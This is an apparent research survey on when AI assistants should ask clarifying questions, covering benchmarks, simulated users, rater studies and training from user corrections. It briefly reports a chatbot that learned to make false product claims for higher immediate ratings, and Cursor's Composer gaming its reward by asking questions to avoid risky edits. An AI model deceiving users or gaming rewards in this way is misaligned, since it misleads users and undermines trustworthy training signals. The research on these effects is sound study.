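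Clarifying questions helped even less in product search, where a request may fit several products. Maverick scored 0.470, Qwen 0.428 and Grok 4.1 Fast −0.065, with normalised regrets of 0.99, 1.07 and 2.01. None of the three did appreciably better than recommending a product immediately. Grok had scored above the other two on factual questions, so a model that clarifies well in one kind of task may not in another.

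### What the benchmark leaves out

RegretBench keeps a request only if its wording suggests the ambiguity and clarification would change the answer. It includes "Who are the main actors in the film Red Dust?" because several films share that title, but excludes "What is Neymar known for?" because almost everyone means the footballer. The remaining cases fairly test whether an assistant can find out what the user means. But because the benchmark leaves out clear requests, it can't penalize an assistant for asking needless questions about them, even if the assistant starts every conversation with a question.

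Two other choices in RegretBench favour asking. All readings are equally likely, so no reading is a better guess than the others. The conversation also ends with the assistant's answer, so a wrong guess loses all the credit (r is always 1 in the earlier notation), even if the user could have corrected it in a few words. In CollabLLM, the simulated user can object and continue the conversation, so the penalty for a wrong guess depends on what happens next.

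However, penalizing the assistant for each token can discourage the specific questions that people tended to ask in the recordings from twelve languages. "Do you mean the fort in Ghana or the one in Curaçao?" is longer than "Which one?", so it gets a larger penalty. RegretBench counts only the assistant's words. CollabLLM also counts the user's, but it applies the same penalty to a word the user reads as to one the user has to think of and type.

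### What a different price would change

The simplest alternative is to deduct a fixed amount for each question. The table below does this in place of RegretBench's token charges and penalties, using the published success rates and question counts for four models. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 1.38 questions per conversation, and K2-V2 asked almost none.

| Price per question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 4.1 | Llama 4 Scout | K2-V2 |
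|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.839 | 0.793 | 0.795 | 0.391 |
| 0.1 | 0.701 | 0.673 | 0.581 | 0.391 |
| 0.3 | 0.425 | 0.434 | 0.153 | 0.391 |
| 0.4 | 0.287 | 0.315 | −0.061 | 0.391 |

Gemini has the highest score of the four models when the penalty per question is below about 0.25, GPT 4.1 when it is between 0.25 and 0.34, and K2-V2 when it is higher. At a penalty of 0.4, each question takes away two-fifths of the value of a right answer, and K2-V2 scores highest despite being wrong about 61% of the time. That penalty would be far too high for help with a tax return but might be reasonable for trivia answered over a car's speaker.

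No single penalty for asking questions suits both cases, so an assistant trained with a fixed penalty will ask too many questions in some situations and too few in others. Berant and colleagues avoid this by stating the penalties for questions and words in the model's input, so that one model can learn to adjust its behavior to them. Training raised the average reward at every combination of penalties they tested. Someone still has to choose the penalties for each situation.

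When a score penalizes long conversations, the unit of length matters as well as the size of the penalty. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, 76 people tried to recreate a picture by describing it to an assistant and answering its questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered an average of 2.81 questions, compared with 4.90 for the untrained one, and took 440 seconds instead of 534. But its questions and their answers were longer, so the conversations contained 267 words instead of 195. The trained assistant's conversations were therefore shorter if we count questions or seconds, but longer if we count words. Its pictures were also closer to the originals. Time is probably the best of these measures, though it doesn't show how hard people had to think.

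A penalty per question also treats all questions alike. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that asking more questions in software tasks didn't consistently raise the success rate, and that users could answer a smaller share of the questions as the number grew. Questions may also do harm that appears only after the answer arrives. In an experiment with 180 people, reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), clarifying questions raised satisfaction, but participants checked the answers less and accepted more wrong ones. Neither CollabLLM's score nor RegretBench's would count that harm.

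### How simulated users differ from people

Both scores depend on language models to play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how realistic such users are. In the study, 451 people and 31 language models acted as customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with some.

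In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave those details in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Overall, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

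These differences could make clarifying questions look more or less useful than they are. A simulated user who volunteers everything leaves less to ask about, so questions look less useful. One who always replies fully and politely makes questions look more productive and less annoying. CollabLLM's instruction to start with a vague request addresses only the first problem. Instructions are also an unreliable way to make simulated users realistic. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

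The result can also be hard to score. The benchmark's automatic check compares the final state of the shop's or airline's database with the expected one. The human customers judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partly successful. Customers can't see the database, so some may have missed a real error. The check also can't tell a completed task from a correct refusal of a request that company policy didn't allow. A formula can therefore misjudge what a conversation achieved even if it measures the cost of a question precisely.

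### Whether the training carries over to people

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether an unrealistic simulated user could still be good enough for training. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, in the same way but with different simulated users. One simulated user was a model prompted to play a user, with a prompt much like CollabLLM's. Another was the same model after further training on real users' messages from WildChat.

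Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with two of the assistants side by side. The assistant trained with the role-played user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the WildChat-based user won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-played user.

In a test with simulated users, judges rated the assistant trained with role-play 88.5 out of 100 when it talked to the user it had trained with, but 72.9 when it talked to the WildChat-based user. The other assistant scored 88.7 and 82.5 with the same two users. A developer who tested the first assistant only with the user it had trained with would have seen a large improvement that people didn't notice.

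On WildBench, a set of real user requests, replacing the role-playing model with a newer and larger one brought no statistically significant gain. But a larger model trained on WildChat raised the assistant's win rate over the untrained version from 68.4% to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a real user.

This seems to conflict with CollabLLM, whose training with a role-played user did produce an assistant that people preferred. The two studies differ in the assistant, the model playing the user, the training reward and how they measured people's opinions. Wu and colleagues asked for ratings during and after a conversation with one assistant, while Suh and colleagues had people choose between two replies at every turn. Those choices are next-reply labels, so they may undervalue a question whose benefit comes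 later. WildBench also judges a single reply. The results are good evidence that the choice of simulated user matters, but they don't show which kind best teaches an assistant when to ask.

Simulated users trained on real messages may respond less realistically as the assistant changes and its conversations become less like the ones in WildChat. They have seen few examples of people answering clarifying questions, because WildChat's assistants rarely asked them. Suh and colleagues suggest keeping simulated conversations short, but they note that an assistant might then not learn to ask questions that help only later in the conversation.

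Role-played users can be good enough when the task gives a clear measure of success. In the picture study, the assistant trained entirely with a role-played user and was rewarded for the share of missing details it recovered. The improvement carried over to people, who wrote their own requests and decided when to stop. In a *UserRL* (2025) test with only five participants, a trained model did better with people than with GPT-4o as the user, scoring 0.78 instead of 0.56 in one game, because people gave fuller hints than "yes", "no" or "maybe".

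Making simulated users more difficult doesn't reliably help either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) removed part of what simulated users told an assistant during training, but this served uncommunicative users no better than training with ideal users did. In the picture study, an assistant trained with impatient simulated users did no better with such users than one trained with patient ones.

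Those impatient simulated users stopped after a random number of questions, whatever the assistant asked. The people in the study answered fewer questions when the assistant asked better ones, perhaps because they felt they had already said enough. An assistant can't learn that a good first question may save the user from answering more later if it trains with a simulated user whose patience doesn't depend on the questions.

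## How human raters and users judge being asked

Most of the experiments so far used simulated users and had programs or language models judge the result. What people think of a clarifying question depends partly on who judges it and when. An outsider can read the transcript, the user can give a verdict as soon as the conversation ends, or the user can wait until they have tried the result. Each of them knows different things:

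| Who judges | What the user meant | The effort of answering | Whether the final answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider reading the transcript | Only if the conversation reveals it | Sees it but doesn't bear it | Only if they check |
| User, just afterwards | Knows | Has just felt it | Often can't tell |
| User, after trying the result | Knows | May have forgotten it | Usually knows |

Suppose a user asks about Louisville, meaning the women's team, and the assistant gives a number for the men's team without saying which team it is for. An outside rater who also thinks of the men's team will approve. The user, who can't see the mistake, may also approve, and may even prefer this reply to a clarifying question that would have taken an extra turn. The question looks like the better choice only once the user repeats the wrong number to someone who knows the right one.

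### Annotators who don't know what users want

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, blame outside raters for some of the guessing. Let U be the value of a response to a user with a particular goal. By their account, training on preference labels maximises the average of

U(goal, request, next reply), over the goals and requests in the annotators' work,

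whereas users need a high average of

U(goal, request, whole conversation), over the goals and requests of real users.

Annotators can also misjudge what users want, which would bias their labels even if they read whole conversations. Suppose 60% of people who ask about Louisville mean the men's team, but annotators believe that 90% do. With the earlier values of r = 0.5 and c = 0.1, an annotator who otherwise weighs everything correctly will value the guess at 0.95 and the question at 0.90, and will pick the guess. For the actual users, the guess is worth only 0.80.

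Herlihy and colleagues add that annotators may like long answers covering every possibility more than users do, since users have to read them, and that annotators may give the feedback they think their employer expects. They didn't test these conjectures on annotators. They tested whether a chatbot trained in the usual way handles vague requests badly, and whether a different way of replying would help.

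A language model labeled 142 (about 24%) of 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public set of chats, as missing important information. For example, one user asked for parking near 72nd Street without naming the city. GPT-4 usually answered such requests directly.

In the main experiment, a simulated user wanted a film that met up to four requirements. The opening request revealed some of them, and the user disclosed the others only if the chatbot asked. Each recommendation's score was the share of requirements it met. Asking up to three questions first scored nothing on the first turn but led to better recommendations than answering directly, especially when the request had revealed at most one requirement. Listing options for every possibility did worse than answering directly, because many of the options were irrelevant.

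Like RegretBench, Herlihy and colleagues' design favours asking, because the conversation ended as soon as the chatbot recommended anything. They measured the burden on the user by the length of the chatbot's first reply, and short questions did best. That measure leaves out the answer the user has to type and the recommendations they still have to read afterwards.

### Two ways to correct the chatbot

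The simpler correction is a prompt telling GPT-4 to ask about important missing details and otherwise to answer. It improved recommendations for the vaguest requests but made little difference for complete ones. GPT-4 also asked too many questions, tending to respond to the vaguest requests with more than three at once. A prompt that only told the model to consider whether it had enough information hardly changed its behaviour.

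The other correction uses whole-dialogue labels, because it learns from the final scores of finished conversations. It sorts replies into types, such as a direct answer, a list of options or a few questions. For a new request, it estimates the final score that each type would lead to by averaging the results for the five most similar requests on record. It then instructs the chatbot to use the type with the highest estimate.

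This method beat GPT-4's default behaviour at every level of vagueness and did slightly better than the prompt. However, Herlihy and colleagues could simulate every type of reply to every request on record. A real chatbot's logs contain only the reply it gave to each request, so clarifying questions could again look harmful if the chatbot asked them mainly about hard requests and the method didn't match requests closely enough. The scores also came from the films' features, so the experiment shows that a chatbot can learn when to ask from conversation-level scores, but not that people would give such scores.

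### Outside raters compared with users

Outside raters and users seem to judge whole conversations differently. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation (2021)* reports that the average rating of individual turns corresponded reasonably well to outside raters' scores for the whole dialogue, but not to users' scores. One possible reason is that users could forget what had happened, while outside raters could reread the dialogue. Later turns also had more influence on the overall rating. A good question at the start may therefore raise a whole-dialogue score mainly through the answer it leads to.

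Outsiders' ratings can be much closer to users' own on single turns. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020), a study of voice assistants, found a correlation of at least 0.8 between trained annotators' ratings of individual turns and users' ratings. Outsiders and users may therefore disagree mostly because of how they sum up a conversation. But neither study separated clarifying questions from other turns, and an outsider is most likely to lack the user's knowledge when judging those questions.

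No published study appears to have had people label the same conversations both ways, first choosing between a question and a guess as the next reply, and then choosing between the finished conversations that followed. The closest ones differ in important respects:

- For *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022), annotators rated three replies in each of 40 conversations and then, on a new page, the conversation as a whole. They couldn't go back and change their earlier ratings. But they gave scores to single replies and never chose between alternatives.
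- *InterMT* has human judgements of both kinds, but the study didn't examine clarifying questions separately.
- In one of the methods that Smith and colleagues compared, a person chatting with a bot chose between two replies at every turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. Nobody saw where the rejected reply would have led.

Asking one user to complete both conversations would fill the gap, although what they learned from the first could affect how they judged the second. Different users with the same goal could each complete one conversation, but then no user could compare the two.

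Human ratings of questions alone don't fill this gap either. In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), ten computing students each compared two sets of clarifying questions for ten vague programming requests. The researchers had checked that every request needed clarification, and both options always asked questions, so the ratings can show which questions the students preferred but not whether the assistant should have asked any.

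### Good questions, bad questions and too many questions

Studies of search engines give the clearest evidence that people judge a question by its quality. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) found that high-quality questions improved search performance and satisfaction, while low- and even medium-quality ones did harm. Users might be better off with no question than with a low- or medium-quality one. A related study, *Asking Clarifying Questions*, found that a good question could make up for an earlier bad one, but that showing only good ones brought larger gains for less effort.

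Users also respond more to some ambiguities than to others. According to *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020), people mostly clicked on a suggested clarification when their search had many possible meanings, or when it had one dominant meaning that they had taken for granted and they noticed the ambiguity only after searching. The second situation resembles the Louisville case, in which the user doesn't realise there is anything to specify.

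People will answer many questions if they can see progress. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), participants looking for a product answered 11 to 21 questions on average. Most continued until they reached the product, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. Between 66 and 84% found the system helpful. The experiment gave them a set goal, so these figures probably overstate the patience of someone who just wants a quick answer.

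Between 12 and 17% of the shoppers' answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for. The simulated users in most training experiments rarely make such mistakes. Suppose 15% of answers to a clarifying question are wrong, and each leads to a response that the user then has to correct. With r = 0.5 and c = 0.1, asking is worth 1 − 0.15 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.825 instead of 0.90. Asking is then better than guessing only if the most likely reading has less than a 65% chance of being right, down from 80%. Users should make fewer mistakes when the question is as simple as "Men's or women's?"

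Agents that carry out tasks on a computer often ask about the wrong things. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark in which nine models served users with different personas, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement that the user had left out. A user could reasonably reject many of the other questions without disliking clarification.

### Asking about health

The most direct comparison in chat comes from Google's *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), in which people discussed their own health questions with different assistants. One assistant asked questions for several turns before answering, and another answered at once and asked questions afterwards. In a first round of ten interviews, eight people preferred the assistant that asked first. One said it was more like talking to a doctor.

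In the next round, the assistant gave longer answers with questions in the middle or at the end. Only one participant in ten answered any of them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. A question that nobody answers can't improve the next reply, so a two-turn label would give it no credit. A developer might wrongly conclude that the question was bad when the problem was its position.

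Sayres and colleagues then put the questions in the main column of the chat and the best available answer in a column beside it. In the final study, 130 people tried this assistant and an unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash in random order, without knowing which was which. The new assistant asked specific clarifying questions in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for Gemini. People preferred the new assistant for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, and how well it understood their goals and fitted their situation. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, help in achieving their goal, or which assistant they would choose next time.

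Clarifying questions suited some requests better than others. When people wanted to know what was causing their symptoms, conversations averaged 5.0 turns with the new assistant and 3.3 with Gemini. For other health questions, they averaged 3.4 turns with the new assistant and 4.4 with Gemini, a difference that could be due to chance. In the interviews, some people who preferred Gemini said they didn't need to narrow down their question.

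The study doesn't quite compare asking with answering, because the new assistant did both at once and had a different layout. Participants also had to spend at least three minutes on each conversation, so the study can't show how many would normally have left. They judged the assistants straight afterwards, without finding out whether the information was right. Sayres and colleagues say it is unclear how well outside raters' judgements match the preferences of the people who asked.

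### When users find out the result

Users who judge a conversation right after it ends can be too favourable to clarifying questions. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences. Everyone then saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. In one case, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it themselves and followed their choice, but recommended a lock whose bracket would take two weeks to arrive.

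| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reviewing each recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Acceptance rose about equally for correct and faulty recommendations, so the questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any recommendation, but not worse at telling good ones from bad. Some of that willingness made sense, because the recommendations now matched their preferences, and requests for a different option because of taste fell from 19% to 11%. But people who had answered questions accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. They may have felt that the assistant had already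 dealt with the part they had discussed.

Zheng and colleagues set the number of errors in advance, whereas a useful question should reduce it. If, as their figures suggest, users accept 39% of faulty answers without questions and 52% with them, an assistant that asks must give at least a quarter fewer faulty answers to keep accepted errors from rising. A satisfied user's label doesn't indicate whether the assistant made that reduction.

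*RLHS* (2025) reports an online experiment in which 200 participants asked a chatbot about products with hidden features and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot, then rated it again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs. One version of the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, and the other on feedback that took a simulated outcome into account.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before the result | Rating after the result | Buyers who returned the product |
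|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| With a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots got similar immediate ratings. The one trained on immediate feedback had learned to make false claims, for instance that a television had 8K resolution, and shoppers liked it until they found out. The shoppers asked the questions in this experiment, so it doesn't show how people judge a chatbot's clarifying questions over time. But users can also fail to notice at first that a chatbot has guessed wrong about an ambiguous request, and they would rate it lower once they did.

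Waiting to collect ratings has drawbacks too. A user who finds out a week later that an answer was wrong may not remember whether the assistant asked anything, and may never return to rate it. A late rating also reflects everything that went wrong, including events unrelated to the conversation.

### Users who want to be asked differently

Even users with the same goal and the same information can judge the same question differently. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built simulated users with 20 preferences. Some want no questions, some want at least three, and others will answer only at the beginning, only one question at a time or only multiple-choice questions. One wants the agent to try the task first and ask only if it gets stuck.

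The agent's reward is the sum of three parts: the task result, the effort it takes to answer its questions, and how well it follows the user's preference. A question is easy if the user can answer it from what they already wanted to say. The agent gains 0.05 if all its questions are easy, loses 0.1 for each one the user can't answer, and loses 0.5 for each one that would require further work from the user, such as inspecting code. Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, with this reward and tested it on vague bug reports, where it had to find the functions that needed changing.

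| Training reward | Finding the right functions (F1) | Sessions with low user effort | Sessions that followed the user's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Task result only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| All three parts | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

An agent rewarded only for the task result did just as well at the task but was worse than the original model at asking in the way the user wanted. A whole-dialogue label based on success alone could have the same effect. In a preliminary experiment, counting effort through the bonus and penalties reduced the agent's questions from 4.65 to 1.10 per session and raised the share of good questions from 51% to 93%.

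The last column has two weaknesses. It counts only sessions in which the agent asked something, so an agent gets no credit for asking nothing when the user wants no questions. The eight preferences that Sun and colleagues held back for testing are also mostly about format, such as questions in capital letters, in Italian or with a joke, so success with them doesn't show that the agent can adapt to a new user's view of how often to ask.

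Sun and colleagues also had 33 people with programming experience work with three agents on 100 software tasks. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the others, and participants considered the number of questions about right in 79% of cases. They gave it an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5. But it resolved only 71% of the problems, compared with 70% for the original model and 85% for GPT-5. Participants evidently valued how the agent worked with them as well as whether it solved the problem.

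These participants could see the full description of the problem and the correct fix, so they were better placed than most users to answer questions and judge the result. They still complained about questions that were too general or repetitive, and about an agent that kept asking for details they didn't have. Training had penalised demanding questions, but the simulated user's judgements of what was demanding didn't match people's, and the trained agent asked more questions that people found demanding than the original model did.

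Timing also matters. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), 18 developers spent five days with an assistant that offered unprompted suggestions. They were more receptive just after finishing some code, and one developer felt that some interruptions at other times were "like advertisement". A clarifying question asked right after a request interrupts very little, but an agent that stops to ask the same question an hour later, when the user has turned to something else, may get a worse rating.

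One label from an average rater can't represent all these users. If half of them prefer a question and half prefer a guess, a reward model trained on their pooled labels will score the two equally, unless the conversation shows which one the user prefers. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each simulated user a known preference and scoring the agent against it. CollabLLM's study with people, by contrast, reported average satisfaction.

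### What OpenAI's published rules say

Developers can also tell a model, or the people who rate it, when to ask. The Model Spec is OpenAI's formal framework for how its models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

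The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a more general rule from an earlier version of the spec: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." This is only a default, which context can override. Stating an assumption can be a good compromise. If an assistant names the men's team in its answer, the user doesn't need an extra turn, and a user who meant the women's team can see the mistake at once.

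When a wrong guess would permanently delete files, the assistant clearly should ask unless it is almost certain. But "as appropriate" doesn't settle ordinary cases. For the Louisville question with p = 0.6 and r = 0.5, asking is worthwhile if c, the burden of an extra turn on the user, is below 0.2. A rater who puts that burden at 0.05 should prefer the question, and one who puts it at 0.3 should prefer the guess. Both would be following the rule, but their labels would train the assistant toward opposite behaviors.

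## STaR-GATE and user corrections: inferring what a user wants

Even raters who agree on the burden of an extra turn may not know what the user meant, and their label rarely shows whether the assistant understood. A conversation can get the same winning label because the assistant understood the request, made a lucky guess, or was pleasant to deal with, or because the user settled for less than they wanted.

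Suppose again that 60% of people who ask about Louisville mean the men's team, and that the assistant gives the men's number without naming the team. Suppose also that 95% of the users it understood are satisfied, as are 60% of those it misread, because they can't see the mistake. Out of 100 users, 57 are satisfied with a right answer and 24 with a wrong one, so a satisfied user's label raises the chance that the assistant understood them from 60% to only about 70%. If the answer names the team, and only 10% of the misread users are satisfied as a result, the same label raises that chance to 93%.

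Users may also be satisfied because they never saw the alternatives. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and gets a decent tomato sauce may rate it highly, even if they would have chosen a lasagna if the assistant had asked. Comparing two conversations doesn't reveal that preference if both end in tomato sauce.

The shopping experiment in *RLHS* did measure this kind of loss. A shopper scores −1 for buying a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television is $500 scores 0.5, however pleased they are. Shoppers using the chatbot trained on immediate feedback averaged −0.16, and their immediate ratings had no significant correlation with their scores. But the researchers could calculate these scores only because they had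 told each participant what to look for.

### STaR-GATE's hidden personas

A developer can also reward a question for the information it gets from the user, even if the user disliked being asked. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) does this with invented users. GPT-4 wrote 110 personas, including the owner of a small Brooklyn bistro who treasures her grandmother's recipe box. The researchers combined these personas with everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview.

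GPT-4 sees both the request and the persona, and writes a personalised "gold" response. Mixtral 8x7B plays the user. Mistral 7B, the model in training, sees only the request and has to ask about the rest. The score of a conversation is

log P₀(gold response | request, questions and answers)

where P₀ is the probability under the original Mistral. Training repeats these steps:

1. For each combination of request and persona, the current model holds ten conversations of up to three turns.
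2. The researchers keep the conversation with the highest score.
3. The current model writes a final response to the kept conversation.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original Mistral on the kept questions and the final responses. They leave the user's answers out of the training target, so the model doesn't learn to imitate users.
5. The new model starts the next round with a different set of requests and personas.

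The simulated user in STaR-GATE never rates anything. A question can raise the score if the user's answer makes the gold response easier to predict, even if the question is blunt. Charm alone has little effect. Li and colleagues' information reward for financial questions works similarly, but it needs a single right answer. STaR-GATE extends the idea to requests for advice, where the best response depends on who is asking.

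The score partly measures information that isn't specific to the user. When Andukuri and colleagues had a different persona answer the questions, the gold response still became more probable over the rounds of training, though by less. Some details help predict a response for almost anyone, and the personas overlap.

The gold response is also only GPT-4's idea of what the person would want. One persona, an astrophysicist called Zara, exchanges letters with a stranger. In her gold response about job interviews, GPT-4 advises her to prepare for unexpected questions, "much like the enigmatic letters you've been receiving". A question that uncovered the letters would probably raise the score but do little to help her get the job.

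### What the trained model learned

The researchers tested the model on new requests and personas. GPT-4, which could see the persona, compared its final responses with those of the original Mistral:

| Version | Best win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Full method | 72% |
| Mistral 7B plays the user in the test | 65% |
| Gemma 7B plays the user in the test | 62% |
| Original model writes the final responses | 57% |
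| Training on the gold responses | Falls at first, then returns to about 50% |
| Training on the questions alone | Falls below 50% |

In the fourth row, the trained model asks the questions but the original model writes the response. This brought only a small improvement, so most of the 72% seems to depend on learning to use the answers. This matches the experiments on financial questions, where models took much longer to learn to answer afterwards than to learn to ask.

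As the last row shows, a model trained only on questions forgot how to respond and kept asking. Training it on its own final responses as well prevents this, because it keeps answering much as it did in the previous round. GPT-4's gold responses can't replace the model's own because they contain persona details that never came up in the conversation, and a model trained on them learned to make up such details.

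STaR-GATE teaches a model what to ask, but not whether to ask. The researchers set the length of each training conversation at random, and the score doesn't penalize questions. One of the requests is "How do I get ahold of my Congressman", which is unlikely to need three turns of questions.

### Learning from "No, I meant..."

Real users don't come with a written persona, but their corrections show what they wanted. "No, I meant the women's team" (a third-position repair) shows both that the model guessed wrong and what the user meant. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the model rewrites the reply that a user objected to. DPO then treats the rewrite as preferred and the original as rejected.

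Such pairs usually train the assistant to guess better rather than to ask. Suppose 40 of 100 users mean the women's team, the assistant always assumes the men's, and half of the 40 users it misreads object. All 20 rewrites give the number for the women's team. A model trained only on these pairs would learn to assume the women's team, which is wrong for the other 60 users.

Jin and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a summary of the user's earlier conversations to the model's input. The model can then learn that a particular user wants vegan recipes without learning that everyone does. This works only if the user's history is relevant to the new request.

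*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that corrections are a noisy signal, partly because they are hard to detect. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that people had marked in complete conversations, and 61% of the turns it flagged contained feedback. Praise can also be misleading, because many of the requests that led to praise in Chatbot Arena chats were attempts to get round the model's safety rules.

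To test corrections as training data, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to requests that had led to complaints, giving it either the request alone or both the request and the complaint. They then trained two small models on the replies. Including the complaint raised scores on a benchmark of short questions in three of four comparisons, but lowered them on longer, more complex requests in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer requests were already clear, and that learning to infer unspoken wishes made the models follow instructions less closely.

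A reward model also compared the two kinds of reply directly. It rated the reply informed by the complaint higher in 19% of comparisons when given only the original request, and in 48% when given the complaint too. Next-reply labels could penalize such replies for the same reason.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the judges for the poor results. They planted errors in good responses and asked models to repair them. The more a correction told Qwen3-8B, the more errors it fixed:

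| What the model was told | Errors fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% |
| That something was wrong | 60% |
| What was wrong | 66% |
| How to fix it | 81% |

In real conversations, feedback raised Qwen's success rate from 26% to 53%, and that of the stronger Gemini 3 Flash from 70% to 89%. When only the reply written with feedback solved the problem, another Gemini model, acting as judge, preferred that reply in just 54% of Qwen's cases and 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's. However, success in real conversations meant addressing the user's complaint, which is easier for a model that has read it. The automatic check for this agreed poorly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24).

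Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the 48% of feedback that would apply to everyone who made the same request. They excluded, for example, feedback from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. This makes sense for improving general answers, but it removes the best evidence for asking clarifying questions. No general answer can suit both vegans and everyone else, but the assistant could have asked which kind of recipe this user wanted.

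### Rewards that misjudge a question

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, learn from the user's next message without first classifying it. They give the model the original conversation again, this time with the next message, o, included as a hint. Each token yᵢ of the earlier reply then gets the score

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

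where x is the conversation before the reply. Training makes tokens with negative scores less likely. If a user asked for only "yes" or "no" and complains about a full sentence, the extra words get negative scores. Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for feedback raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3% to 51.9%.

This formula would probably penalize a useful clarifying question. Suppose the assistant asks "Men's or women's?" and the user replies "Women's." With that reply as a hint, the model would no longer need to ask and would give the women's number. If the probability of asking falls from 0.30 to 0.02, the question's tokens get a total score of log(0.02/0.30), or about −2.7. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested general helpfulness, instruction following and knowledge, so their benchmarks wouldn't show whether the model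 had stopped asking questions in cases where it should ask.

Other rewards from real users can favour questions too much if they penalize mistakes but not needless questions. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its model Composer on how users respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that edits were becoming rarer and changed the reward.

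### Users who say nothing

Satisfied users and users who give up can leave identical logs. If p is the chance that the assistant's guess is right and k is the share of misread users who object, a developer who counts silence as success will estimate the guess's accuracy as

1 − (1 − p)k

With p = 0.6 and k = 0.5, the guess appears to be right 80% of the time. With the earlier values of r = 0.5 and c = 0.1, asking would seem to have no benefit. But r = 0.5 assumed that users correct wrong guesses. If an uncorrected mistake loses the full value of the answer, the average loss from a wrong guess is 0.75, and asking is better whenever p is below about 0.87. So when users stay silent, wrong guesses look rarer than they are and each one does more harm.

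A developer could estimate k by surveying a random sample of users who left without complaint. Dividing the observed correction rate by k gives the true error rate, which in this example is 20% divided by 0.5, or 40%.

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how often users stay silent when an assistant fails. Claude Opus 4.6 found some kind of failure in 63% of 100,000 WildChat conversations, and in 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. One common type is the "silent mismatch", in which the assistant pursues a different goal from the user's and neither mentions it.

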